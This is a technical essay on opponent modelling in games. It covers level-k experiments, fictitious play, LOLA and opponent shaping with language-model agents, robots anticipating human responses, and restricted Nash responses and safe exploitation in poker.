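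In a working version of the article, Alaoui and Penta (2014) report results for 120 students at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. They grouped some students by subject (mathematics and sciences, or humanities) and the others by their score on a test of logic puzzles. They expected students to regard the scientists and high scorers as better at this kind of game. Each student played against someone from their own group and someone from the other group. In a third condition, the student played against a number that a member of the other group had chosen when playing against another member of that group. The students didn't see any results until the end. The table gives the average choices.

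| Opponent | Scientists and high scorers, bonus 20 | Same students, bonus 80 | Humanities students and low scorers, bonus 20 | Same students, bonus 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group | 17.3 | 16.8 | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| Other group | 17.7 | 17.1 | 16.8 | 15.6 |
| Other group, playing its own members | 18.0 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 15.5 |

Every average fell when the bonus rose, and all six differences were statistically significant. On its own, a lower average is weak evidence of deeper thinking, because students who picked at random would average 15.5. But the most common choices also moved, mostly from 19 and 18 to 18 and 17, which random picking wouldn't produce.

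Still, a larger bonus can lower someone's choice without making them think further. Suppose a student believes the opponent will choose 20 with 20% probability, 19 with 30%, 18 with 40% and 17 with 10%. With a bonus of 20, the student can expect 28 tokens from choosing 18 and 26 from choosing 17. With a bonus of 80, the student can expect 46 from choosing 18 and 50 from choosing 17. The student should switch from 18 to 17 with the same beliefs, because giving up one token matters less when the bonus is larger. Alaoui and Penta's results fit their model, but they don't rule out this simpler explanation.

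The evidence that students adjusted to their opponents is more mixed. With the small bonus, the scientists and high scorers chose higher numbers against the other group, as if they expected that group to reason less deeply. The difference was marginally significant in the second condition and clear in the third. It disappeared with the large bonus. The humanities students and low scorers chose much the same numbers against everyone.

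Choosing 11, the equilibrium, would have earned the least in nearly all conditions. The best choices were 18 and 17, which are two and three steps from the obvious choice.

### What a third level adds

How much each level of reasoning helps depends on who else is playing. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) examined this in *How Much Does it Help to Know What she Knows you Know?* by having simulated agents compete in four games. A zero-order agent lacks *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about what others believe and want. A first-order agent considers what its opponent believes and wants. A second-order agent also considers that the opponent may be reasoning about it in the same way.

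In all four games, first-order and second-order agents clearly outperformed opponents with less theory of mind. Adding third-order reasoning brought a much smaller advantage. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014), in *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, found a similar pattern when agents traded. First-order agents made better offers than zero-order agents, and second-order agents did better still by taking competing offers into account, but the gains seemed to diminish after that.

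The cognitive hierarchy gives one reason to expect this. Few players think deeply, so a player who already allows for the shallower ones gains little by reasoning further. But the example of the doors shows that a planner shouldn't always stop at level 2. Against a level-3 intruder who tries A, a level-2 guard covers B and loses 9, while a level-4 guard covers A and loses nothing. The simulations suggest that such opponents are seldom worth preparing for in the games that de Weerd and colleagues studied, but they don't show how often a planner will meet one elsewhere.

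### Why it pays to know what others want

A planner who faces the same situation repeatedly may not need any levels of reasoning about the opponent, because the planner can try each action and repeat whatever works. Robalino and Robson (2016), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, argue that the advantage of understanding other people's preferences comes from new situations.

Suppose a planner chooses between two options, each of which lets an opponent pick one of two outcomes. With 20 possible outcomes, there are 190 pairs the opponent could face, and 17,955 ways to offer the planner two different pairs. A planner who learns only which option worked in each situation has to learn thousands of situations separately. A planner who learns the opponent's preferences needs to know at most 190 comparisons, and can infer many of those. If the opponent prefers money to fame and fame to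 safety, the planner can predict a choice between money and safety without having seen one.

Robalino and Robson studied this difference in a model of evolution. When new circumstances kept arising, agents who could learn others' preferences had a clear advantage over less sophisticated agents because they could apply what they had already learned. The advantage remained even when the ability itself had a small drawback.

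Their argument also offers a way round the problem Lucas identified. A planner can infer what people want from their behaviour under an old policy, and use that to predict how they would respond to a new one. This works only if people's preferences stay the same when the policy changes and they know how to get what they want. If they are still finding out how, the planner also has to predict how they will learn.

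## Predicting how an opponent will learn

A planner's model of an opponent can be exactly right when the planner builds it and wrong a month later, because the opponent has since learned from what the planner did. Most of the examples so far have skipped this learning. The second of the two firms moved straight to its best response, and the guard's most dangerous intruder had already worked out the guard's policy. An opponent that takes time to adjust behaves differently while it is learning, and a planner who knows how it learns can sometimes steer it.

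### Fictitious play

*Fictitious play*, which the mathematician George Brown introduced in 1951, is one of the oldest models of learning in games. Each player tracks how often the opponent has taken each action, treats those frequencies as fixed probabilities, and plays a best response to them. This works well against an intruder who tries door A with a fixed probability, because the frequency the guard observes tends to get closer to that probability over time.

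Suppose instead that the guard and the intruder both use fictitious play. The guard covers A as long as the intruder has tried it on more than a quarter of nights. The intruder tries A as long as the guard has covered it on fewer than three-quarters of nights. Both start at A, and neither switches when the counts make both doors equally good.

| Nights | Guard covers | Intruder tries | Loss per night |
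|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 0 |
| 2–5 | A | B | 3 |
| 6–7 | B | B | 0 |
| 8–9 | B | A | 9 |
| 10–17 | A | A | 0 |
| 18–45 | A | B | 3 |

On night 18, the guard puts the chance of an attempt on A at 65%. The intruder then goes to B for 28 nights in a row, and the guard stays at A throughout because the old attempts on A count as much as the new ones on B. The guard's figures summarize the past correctly, but the intruder no longer behaves that way. These runs at one target also get longer as the record grows.

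Over the long run, the guard's proportions approach the equilibrium odds and the average loss approaches 2.25 a night. Fictitious play guarantees this convergence in any two-player zero-sum game, but not in all games. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley described a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which two players who both use fictitious play cycle forever.

Even in the guard's game, the guarantee fails against an intruder who knows that the guard is counting. This intruder can do the same sums, predict where the guard will be and go to the other door. The guard loses 9 when the intruder tries A once, and then returns to A for about three nights. The intruder uses B on those nights, and the guard loses 3 each time. The average loss is 4.5 a night, the same as if the intruder could see the guard.

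The usual repair is to add randomness. In *smooth fictitious play*, the player adds a random amount to the estimated value of each action before choosing the best, so an opponent can't predict the choice exactly. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to language models that bargain repeatedly with the same partner. One model reads the record of past negotiations and imitates the partner. Another proposes several strategies, plays each one forward against the imitation and uses the one that does best. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they model the partner as if its behaviour never changed, but reply that, in simple games, smooth fictitious play still brings the average standard regret close to zero in the long run. Standard regret, however, ignores how the partner would have reacted to a different policy.

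### Adding the opponent's next step

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a method, LOLA for short, that takes the opponent's learning into account directly. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers that define the planner's policy and the opponent's, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) be the rewards each can expect. A *naive learner* treats the other side as fixed and takes a small step in whichever direction increases its own reward. If the opponent learns this way, its next step is

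Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂,

where η is the size of the step. V₂ depends on θ₁ as well as θ₂, so the planner's policy affects which way the opponent moves. A naive planner would try to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA planner tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its reward after the opponent has taken its next step. For a small step, this is roughly

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂.

Differentiating with respect to θ₁ gives the planner's own step, which for policies with a single number each is

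Δθ₁ = δ · [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · ∂V₁/∂θ₂ · ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂],

where δ is the planner's step size. The first term in the brackets is ordinary naive learning. The second multiplies how much the planner gains from a change in the opponent's policy by how much the planner can alter the direction in which the opponent learns. Foerster and colleagues drop a third term, which comes from the planner's influence on how much the opponent's step is worth to it, because they want the method to concentrate on shaping the opponent.

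The two firms show what the extra term does. Their policies are their outputs, a and b, and the first firm's profit is a(12 − a − b). When both produce 4, the naive term is 12 − 2a − b = 0, so a naive firm keeps its output the same. The extra term is η × (−a) × (−1) = 4η, which is positive, so it pushes the first firm to produce more. The rival will then learn to produce less, which raises the first firm's profit. The table shows where the firms end up.

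| First firm | Second firm | Outputs | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| LOLA, η = 0.1 | Naive | 4.3 and 3.9 | 16.5 and 14.9 |
| LOLA, η = 0.5 | Naive | 6 and 3 | 18 and 9 |
| LOLA, η = 0.5 | LOLA, η = 0.5 | 4.8 and 4.8 | 11.5 and 11.5 |

With η = 0.5, the LOLA firm predicts that its rival will reach its best response in a single step, so it arrives at the leader's output of 6. With η = 0.1, the firm anticipates only a fraction of the rival's cut in output and gets only part of the benefit.

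In the last row, each firm expects the other to give way, and both do worse than naive firms. *COLA* (2022) describes this behaviour as "arrogant", because LOLA agents assume they can shape a naive opponent without having to adapt to any shaping in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) also attributes LOLA's failures to agents that press ahead because they expect the opponent to comply. It restores the dropped term as part of a more stable method. Restoring the term alone is not enough to fix this. If both firms use it with η = 0.5, each produces 6 and earns nothing.

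### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Foerster and colleagues' best-known result comes from a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which arrogance did no harm. Each player loses 1 per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3. A policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The table gives the average reward per round when each learner can calculate its expected reward exactly.

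| Learners | First learner | Second learner |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA and second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

Naive learners nearly always ended up defecting. Pairs of LOLA learners mostly arrived at tit-for-tat without being programmed to. In 50 training runs, their play matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for naive pairs. The second-order learner, which assumes that its opponent uses LOLA, did slightly worse than an ordinary LOLA learner would have in its place.

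A naive learner also benefited from being shaped by LOLA, doing better than it did against another naive learner. But the effect depends on the game. With the two firms, the naive rival's profit fell from 16 to 9.

LOLA requires the opponent's parameters and rewards, and assumes that the opponent learns naively. Foerster and colleagues tested it with and without access to the parameters in a game where a red and a blue agent collect coins, and each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour when they could read each other's parameters, and about 60% when they had to infer the parameters from behaviour.

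The method also takes too much computation for large models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) notes that the computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. Five parameters give 25 pairs, and two billion give 4 × 10¹⁸. Researchers have since developed several methods that shape opponents without calculating their learning step.

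### Imagining a better opponent

A planner can also predict how an opponent will improve without trying to steer it. *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) does this by simulation. The planner first learns a model of the game's physics and rewards by practising against a range of opponents. It then builds a series of imagined opponents.

1. Fit a level-0 opponent to the real opponent's observed actions.
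2. In the simulated game, let the planner play its policy for facing that opponent. Try out many random sequences of replies, and record the opening moves of those that serve the opponent best.
3. Train a copy of the level-0 opponent on these moves. The result is level 1, an opponent that has learned to beat the planner's present policy.
4. Let the planner respond to level 1, and repeat the process to produce level 2 and so on.

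The real opponent's level is unknown, so the planner prepares for a weighted mixture of these levels. After each real action, it gives more weight to the imagined opponents that were more likely to take that action. Suppose three imagined opponents start with equal weights and would try door B with probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%. If the real intruder tries B, Bayes' rule changes the weights to 10%, 60% and 30%. A second attempt on B changes them to about 2%, 78% and 20%. Yu and colleagues also give older observations less influence, so that the weights can follow an opponent that is still improving.

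They tested the method in a football game where the planner controls a goalkeeper facing a shooter. Some shooters kept a fixed policy, some continued to learn, and some both learned and predicted the goalkeeper's behaviour. The table gives the goalkeeper's win rates.

| Goalkeeper's method | Fixed shooter | Learning shooter | Learning and predicting shooter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined opponents | 59.5% | 51.3% | 64.2% |
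| Meta-MAPG, which allows for other agents' learning | 44.4% | 36.6% | 31.1% |
| Standard learning, no opponent model | 40.6% | 21.5% | 25.8% |
| A later version of LOLA | 33.0% | 25.2% | 18.4% |

The lead over Meta-MAPG is about 15 percentage points against both fixed and learning shooters, which means much of it must come from something other than predicting how a shooter will learn. Yu and colleagues isolated the effect of that prediction better in a second test, where they removed the imagined improvements and kept only level 0, the model of the opponent's present behaviour. The planner then did about as well as before against fixed opponents but worse against those that learned.

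Adding levels compounds errors, because each level builds on the one below. The planner also needs to know what the opponent wants. In a zero-sum game, it can take the opponent's reward to be the opposite of its own, but in other games Yu and colleagues assume that the planner can observe the opponent's rewards during practice.

### Shaping by trial and error

LOLA accounts for one step of the opponent's learning, but teaching an opponent usually takes many steps. *Model-free opponent shaping*, or M-FOS, which Lu and others introduced in 2022, treats a whole game as one move in a longer contest. The opponent updates its policy between games, and the planner learns which behaviour earns the most reward over the series. The planner needs no formula for how the opponent learns, because it observes the results.

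*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted this approach to language models. Two copies of a small model, with about two billion parameters, played repeated games by outputting a single letter for each move. One, the naive learner, saw the previous round and updated its parameters after every 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, also saw a running count of past outcomes. It updated only after the naive learner had updated five times, so it learned from the combined effect of those changes. The table shows average rewards per round after training, over five runs, or ten for pairs of naive learners in the chicken game and the stag hunt.

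| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive opponent of the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In chicken, each player can swerve or go straight, and both suffer if neither swerves. In the stag hunt, both do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare alone is safer.

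The naive learner could have earned at least 1 a round in the prisoner's dilemma by always defecting, and broken even in matching pennies by tossing a coin. Learning left it worse off than these fixed policies would have. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it further. In the stag hunt, where the two players' interests coincide, nine in ten pairs of naive learners had settled for hunting hares, and the shaper's method helped both players.

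Garcia Segura and colleagues checked that the extra information alone didn't explain the results. A naive learner given a summary of the current game was not an effective shaper. But the researchers tested only one small model, and each shaper trained against the opponent it went on to exploit, which a negotiator meeting a stranger can't do.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that situation. Its system, DUOS, learns a rule for updating a policy and then applies it to a new random policy in each contest. In use, DUOS has access only to the moves and its own rewards. When it played the prisoner's dilemma against a naive learner, both sides cooperated about half the time at first. After 50 matches of 20 rounds, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%.

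To test whether DUOS's final policy would make any opponent cooperate, Lee and colleagues replayed the contests with DUOS using that policy throughout. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The earlier cooperation therefore depended on the order in which DUOS changed its behaviour, and an analyst who studied only the final policy could not have explained it.

The same study shows that a shaper can do badly against an opponent that won't yield. Lee and colleagues entered DUOS, M-FOS, a related shaper and a naive learner, among others, in a tournament of chicken. M-FOS and the related shaper kept going straight, and they crashed because DUOS wouldn't swerve for them. On a scale where the best entrant scores 1 and the worst 0, these two shapers scored 0 and 0.03, and the naive learner scored 0.87. Lee and colleagues suspect that the two had learned mainly to exploit, because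 they had trained only against naive learners. DUOS failed in the coin-collecting game, where it learned in almost the same way as a standard learner and didn't shape its opponent at all.

### Training for cooperation

When both sides can shape, each has a reason to reward the other for cooperating. Piche and colleagues use a method called *Advantage Alignment* to teach this to language models. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out than the agent's average in that situation. Standard training reinforces an action at time t in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment uses

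A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σ_{k<t} γ^{t−k} A₁(k),

where A₂ is the other agent's advantage, γ discounts more distant rounds and β sets the strength of the new term. The sum measures how well the agent has been doing recently.

Suppose a generous move leaves the agent worse off by 1 and the other agent better off by 1, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. If the agent's advantage in the only earlier round was 2, the total is −1 + 0.9 × 1 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.62, so training encourages the generous move. If that advantage was −2, the total is −2.62, and training discourages the move more strongly than usual. The agent learns to be generous after doing well and to retaliate after doing badly, much like tit-for-tat.

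Piche and colleagues found that standard training made several open language models greedy in all three games they tested, although the models had initially tended to cooperate. Models trained with Advantage Alignment earned higher rewards by cooperating, and a naive learner trained against a fixed copy of one of these models failed to exploit it. Advantage Alignment needs the other agent's rewards only during training.

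In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained cooperation without any special term. Each agent played half its games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma against another learning agent and half against simple opponents with randomly chosen policies. Nobody told the agents whom they were facing, so they had to work it out from the moves and adjust within a game of 100 rounds. Both learning methods the researchers tried led to cooperation. When the agents knew who their opponent was, or met only other learners, they ended up defecting.

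Weis and colleagues explain this in three steps, each of which they tested. An agent that has practised against varied opponents learns to adjust quickly to whoever it meets. This makes it exploitable, and a new agent trained against a frozen copy of it learned to extract an unfair share. But when two such extortioners trained against each other, each pushed the other into cooperating more. The evidence covers only small networks in a single game, but it suggests that adaptability, which made the naive learners above easy to exploit, can also help to sustain cooperation when both sides have it.

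### Robots that people make way for

People near a robot respond to its movements, usually without wanting to obstruct it. A common way to guide a robot through a crowd is to forecast each person's path, treat people as moving obstacles and look for a safe route between them. Trautman and Krause (2010) studied why robots guided this way tend to freeze. In a dense crowd, every route looks dangerous, so the robot stops.

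Trautman and Krause argued that making forecasts more accurate isn't enough if the robot predicts each person's path separately from its own. People walking close together may leave no gap until someone heads towards them, and then they make room. Trautman and Krause's method predicts the paths of the robot and the people jointly, and treats combinations in which any two of them get too close as unlikely.

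Suppose a robot has to pass four people, and each has a 30% chance of being in its way if they ignore it. The chance of a clear path is then 0.7⁴, or 24%, so a cautious robot waits. But if each person in the way steps aside 95% of the time, the chance of a conflict with each person falls to 1.5%, and the chance of getting past all four rises to 94%. The cautious robot may have an excellent model of how people walk when no robot is coming, but waiting keeps it from seeing how they would respond if it moved.

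Sadigh and colleagues (2016) applied similar reasoning to cars. They assumed that a human driver chooses the action u_H that best serves the driver's own aims, given the automated car's action u_R. The car then chooses u_R to maximise

R(u_R, u_H*(u_R)),

where R is the car's reward and u_H*(u_R) is the driver's best response. As in LOLA, a small change in the car's action has two effects, a direct one on the car's reward and an indirect one through the other driver. A car that treats the other driver's speed as fixed waits for a gap before changing lanes. A car that uses this model may start to move across, because it predicts that the driver behind will slow down and create one.

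Unlike the opponent in LOLA, whose policy changes, the driver in this model has fixed aims and only reacts to the car's current movement. The model doesn't cover what drivers learn about the car over months.

### People who learn what a machine will do

Nikolaidis and colleagues (2017) modelled people who may change how they work after experience with a robot partner. People differ in how willing they are to change, so the robot estimates each person's willingness. For example, a person and a robot are carrying a table through a door, and the person turns it one way when the robot has information that the other way is better. The robot can keep trying to turn the table the better way or follow the person.

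Suppose half of people are flexible and switch 80% of the time when the robot insists, while the other half are stubborn and switch 10% of the time. The robot begins with a 45% chance of success.

| Refusals so far | Chance that the person is flexible | Chance that insisting works next time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% |
| 1 | 18% | 23% |
| 2 | 5% | 13% |

A robot that always insists will annoy stubborn partners, but if it always gives in, it will never learn which partners would have changed. Insisting once or twice at the start is therefore partly an experiment, like a firm keeping its output fixed for several periods to see how a rival responds.

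People also learn things that a machine's designers would prefer them not to. Suppose a driverless car always gives way when another driver pushes in. Pushing in saves the driver 5 seconds if the car yields, but causes a near miss if it doesn't, which the driver considers as bad as losing 60 seconds. Pushing in is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the car will yield is above 60/65, or about 92%. A driver who starts as if they had seen the car yield once and refuse once, and estimates the chance from the share of times it yielded, passes that threshold after watching it yield to others twelve times.

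If the designers fitted a model of drivers to the first few encounters, it would correctly predict that this driver will hold back. After the twelfth encounter the prediction would be wrong, even though the car and the driver's aims had not changed. To foresee the change in the driver's behaviour, the designers would need to model what drivers believe about the car and how each encounter alters that belief. They could then predict what drivers would learn from a car that sometimes holds its position when it is safe to do so.

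## What a wrong model of the opponent costs

Designers' predictions of what drivers will learn may be wrong. A planner that acts on a prediction gives up some protection in return for a better result if the prediction is right. If the opponent behaves differently, the planner may do worse than if it had made no prediction.

### The guard who trusts a habit

Covering door A on a random three-quarters of nights keeps the guard's average loss to 2.25. Suppose the guard comes to believe that the intruder always tries door B. Covering B more often reduces the loss if the belief is right, but it leaves door A, where a break-in causes a larger loss, unguarded more often.

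| Nights at door A | Loss if the intruder always tries B | Loss if the intruder switches to A |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 6.75 |
| None | 0 | 9 |

For every 1 the guard saves by being right, the guard risks losing 3 more by being wrong. Let p be the share of nights at door A, and let c be the probability, in the guard's view, that the intruder really has the habit. If the intruder doesn't, assume the worst, which is an intruder who knows p and goes wherever the guard will lose more. As long as p is no more than 3/4, that means door A. The guard's expected loss is then

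c × 3p + (1 − c) × 9(1 − p) = 9(1 − c) + (12c − 9)p.

If c is above 3/4, the last term grows with p, so the guard should never cover A. If c is below 3/4, the guard should raise p to the safe policy of 3/4, but no further, because the responding intruder would then switch to B. A guard who is 80% confident therefore does better by covering only B, with an expected loss of 1.8 instead of the safe policy's 2.25. At 60% confidence, the expected loss from covering only B would be 3.6.

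Covering A half the time minimizes the average loss only when c is exactly 3/4. It suits a guard who wants to exploit the habit but can't tolerate an average loss above 4.5.

A run of visits to B is poor grounds for confidence, because the visits may be bait. While the guard keeps to the safe odds, both doors are equally good for the intruder, who can therefore spend a month baiting the guard at B without losing anything.

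The same trade-off appears in matching pennies, played for a stake of 1. Suppose one player follows a forecast of the other's choice with probability λ and tosses a coin the rest of the time. If the forecast is right, the player wins λ on average, 1 − λ less than the best possible result of 1. If it is wrong, the player loses λ on average, a shortfall of 1 + λ. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) shows that any strategy with a shortfall of at most 1 − λ when the forecast is right must risk a shortfall of at least 1 + λ when it is wrong.

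Before building a model of the opponent, a planner can also estimate how much a perfect one would help. Borghetti (2008), in *Opponent Modeling in Interesting Adversarial Environments*, calculates limits on this value that depend only on the game, not on the opponent. He imagines an oracle that reveals something about the opponent, then calculates how much better the planner could do with that information. An oracle that told the guard which door the intruder would try tonight would save at most 2.25 a night compared with the safe policy. An oracle that revealed only the intruder's odds of trying each door would save nothing against an intruder who knew about it and tried A a quarter of the time.

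### Restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, turn the guard's calculation into a general method. A planner who only partly believes its model of the opponent solves an altered game, in which the opponent must follow the model with probability c and may otherwise do whatever harms the planner most. The planner's equilibrium strategy in this game is called a *restricted Nash response*. Shan and Zhuang's model of a partly strategic terrorist has a similar structure.

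The method gives an ordinary equilibrium policy when c is 0 and a best response to the model when c is 1. In the guard's game, the policy jumps from one to the other when c passes 0.75. Poker has far more decisions, so a player can exploit some of an opponent's weaknesses without exposing itself everywhere, and the policy changes more gradually as c rises.

Johanson and colleagues prove that no policy can do better against the model than a restricted Nash response without being more exploitable. A policy that did better against the model and was no more exploitable would also do better in the altered game, since it would do at least as well against the unrestricted opponent. That is impossible, because the restricted response is already the best reply in that game.

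They tested the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They first built ordinary best responses, typically by watching a poker program play five million hands, counting how often it took each action in each kind of situation, and computing the best reply to those frequencies. Then they built restricted responses to the same programs, choosing c so that a perfect opponent could win only about 100 units a hand more from the restricted response than from an equilibrium player. A unit is a thousandth of a small bet, and a player who folds every hand loses 750 units a hand. The table gives average winnings per hand for three of the seven programs they modelled. "Others" means the remaining six programs and a near-equilibrium player.

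| Program modelled | Best response, against it | Best response, worst result against others | Restricted response, against it | Restricted response, worst result against others | Near-equilibrium player, against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −231 | 85 | −23 | 36 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −701 | 582 | −45 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −557 | 293 | −29 | 41 |

A60 was a failed experiment and a very weak player, yet it beat every best response designed for a different program, one of them by 557 units a hand.

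Even a small error in the model substantially reduced the winning margin. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, differed only in how long their designers had let the same calculation run. The best response to S1239 beat it by 106, but the best response to S1399 beat S1239 by only 75. With restricted responses, the margins were 111 and 105, so using the wrong model lowered the margin by only 6.

The restricted responses were most useful when the player knew roughly which opponent it was facing. Averaged over all eight opponents, the near-equilibrium player won 56 units a hand. The seven restricted responses averaged between 43 and 78, and only four of them averaged more than the near-equilibrium player. The best responses averaged between −148 and 3. A player that didn't know which of these programs it would face would have gained little from choosing a restricted response at random.

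A player can instead prepare several responses and learn during the match which works best. Johanson and colleagues tried this with responses to four programs, in matches of 1,000 hands. Against two competition programs not used in the preparation, the player with restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium player, while the player with best responses did poorly. None of these opponents changed its strategy in reply, so the tests show the effect of modelling the wrong opponent but don't show how the player would do against one that adapts.

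### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response still accepts some risk from the first hand. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015), Ganzfried and Sandholm asked whether a player could exploit an opponent while guaranteeing, on average, at least the value of the game. They had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, but found that it can be done when the opponent makes a particular kind of mistake, which they call a *gift*.

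*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes a gift as an opponent's strategy that isn't a best response to some equilibrium policy of the planner's. The guard with two doors never receives a gift, because both doors are equally good for the intruder against the safe odds. Even if the intruder tried door B for a thousand nights, the guard still couldn't safely exploit it.

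Adding a third door, C, makes gifts possible, because under the safe policy an intruder who uses it saves the guard 1.25 a night. The guard can keep a running total of these savings and risk no more than that amount.

| What happens | Guard's policy | Expected loss per night | Running total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder tries C for six nights | Safe odds | 1 | 7.5 |
| Intruder tries B | Covers only B | 0 | 9.75 |
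| Intruder tries A | Covers only B | 9 | 3 |

Covering only B could lose the guard 9 in one night, which is 6.75 more than the safe policy would lose, so the guard can't risk it until the sixth visit to C. After the bad final night, the guard has lost 15 over eight nights, against 18 for the safe policy. That lead of 3 is less than the 6.75 at risk, so the guard must stop covering only B.

The total counts expected losses, not actual ones. If the guard happens to be at door A when the intruder tries it, that is luck and doesn't show that the intruder made a mistake. In poker, the player also can't see what the opponent would have done with other cards. The method therefore cautiously assumes that the opponent would have played as well as possible in every situation the player didn't observe.

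Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms differ in when they risk the total. One risks whatever is available straight away. Another plays an equilibrium policy until the total is large enough to cover the risk of a full best response, and a variant waits until the total would cover that risk in every remaining round. Ganzfried and Sandholm tested the algorithms in Kuhn poker, a tiny three-card game. The more aggressive safe methods won significantly more than a player who only chose among equilibrium policies. Against strong opponents who changed their play, all the safe methods did significantly better than an unrestricted best response.

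These methods need an exact equilibrium, which nobody can compute for the largest poker games. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst result the planner's starting policy could lead to. A guard who covers A on 70% of nights instead of 75% could lose 2.7 a night, so that guard would measure savings against a loss of 2.7. This guarantee is weaker, but the planner can calculate it for the policy it actually has.

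A planner who watches the opponent for longer may still need such protection. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) shows that existing methods for games with hidden information may never arrive at an opponent's true strategy, even if that strategy is fixed.

### When no model beats a wrong one

A poker player without a trustworthy model of the opponent can play an approximate equilibrium strategy. But many games have too many possible moves to compute an equilibrium in time, so such a planner needs some other default. Goodman and Lucas (2020), in *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?*, measured how accurate a model has to be to help in a game of this kind. They used Ground War, in which two armies fight over a map of eight to ten connected points.

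They compared two planning programs, each of which simulated 50 possible futures before every decision.

- *Rolling horizon evolution* starts with a plan of up to four actions, changes it at random, simulates the result and keeps the new plan if it scores better.
- *Monte Carlo tree search* builds a tree of possible actions and spends more of its simulations on the branches that have done well so far.

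Either program can include a rule for what the enemy will do during the simulations. Goodman and Lucas used simple rules that differed mainly in how large an advantage the enemy needed before attacking. The table shows the percentage of 500 games that each planner won against a cautious enemy, which attacks only at odds of 10 to 1, and a bolder one, which attacks at 3 to 1. In the "wrong model" row, the planner simulated the other enemy.

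| Planner's model | Evolution, cautious enemy | Evolution, bolder enemy | Tree search, cautious enemy | Tree search, bolder enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 62.8 | 49.6 | 53.4 |
| Right model | 57.0 | 65.4 | 56.6 | 63.4 |
| Wrong model | 48.0 | 55.0 | 51.8 | 52.2 |

With 500 games, each figure could easily be off by two or three points, so the small gains in the first two columns might be chance. In a larger test of 2,000 games per setting, evolution did benefit from an accurate model of the cautious enemy, but the benefit disappeared once the real enemy was willing to attack at odds of 8 to 1 or lower. A wrong model hurt tree search much less, and against the cautious enemy it did better with any of the models tested than with none.

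In a tournament against a range of opponents, evolution won 57% of its games without an opponent model and between 51% and 54% with one. Tree search had its highest win rate, 54.5%, when it also used its own search to choose the enemy's moves.

Having no model here means assuming that the enemy will never give another order. This is also a wrong model, and Goodman and Lucas call its success counter-intuitive. They suspected that a wrong model harms evolution more than tree search because evolution puts as much effort into its fourth action as its first, so its plans rely on predictions of what the enemy will do much later. Tree search concentrates on the first action. When they shortened evolution's plans to a single action, a wrong model did somewhat less harm, but performance still fell steeply, so plan length explains only part of the difference.

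The comparison also favoured the planners that used an opponent model. Goodman and Lucas gave every planner the same number of simulations, but adding a model roughly doubled the time each decision took, because the simulations then had more orders to process. With equal time instead, a planner without a model could have run about twice as many simulations.

### People as laboratory attackers

People make different mistakes from poker programs, and researchers have disagreed about whether a defender should try to predict those mistakes. They have studied the question in *security games*, in which a defender divides a few guards among several targets and a person playing the attacker chooses which target to attack. The attacker knows how likely each target is to be guarded, but not where the guards are at that moment.

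Pita and colleagues (2012) argued against modelling human behaviour in detail. Their method, MATCH, starts from the target that a perfectly rational attacker would choose, then limits how much more the defender can lose if a person chooses a different one. The limit rises with the amount the attacker gives up by choosing differently. Suppose the best target is worth 5 to the attacker and another is worth 4. In the simplest version, an attack on the second target may leave the defender at most 1 worse off than an attack on the first.

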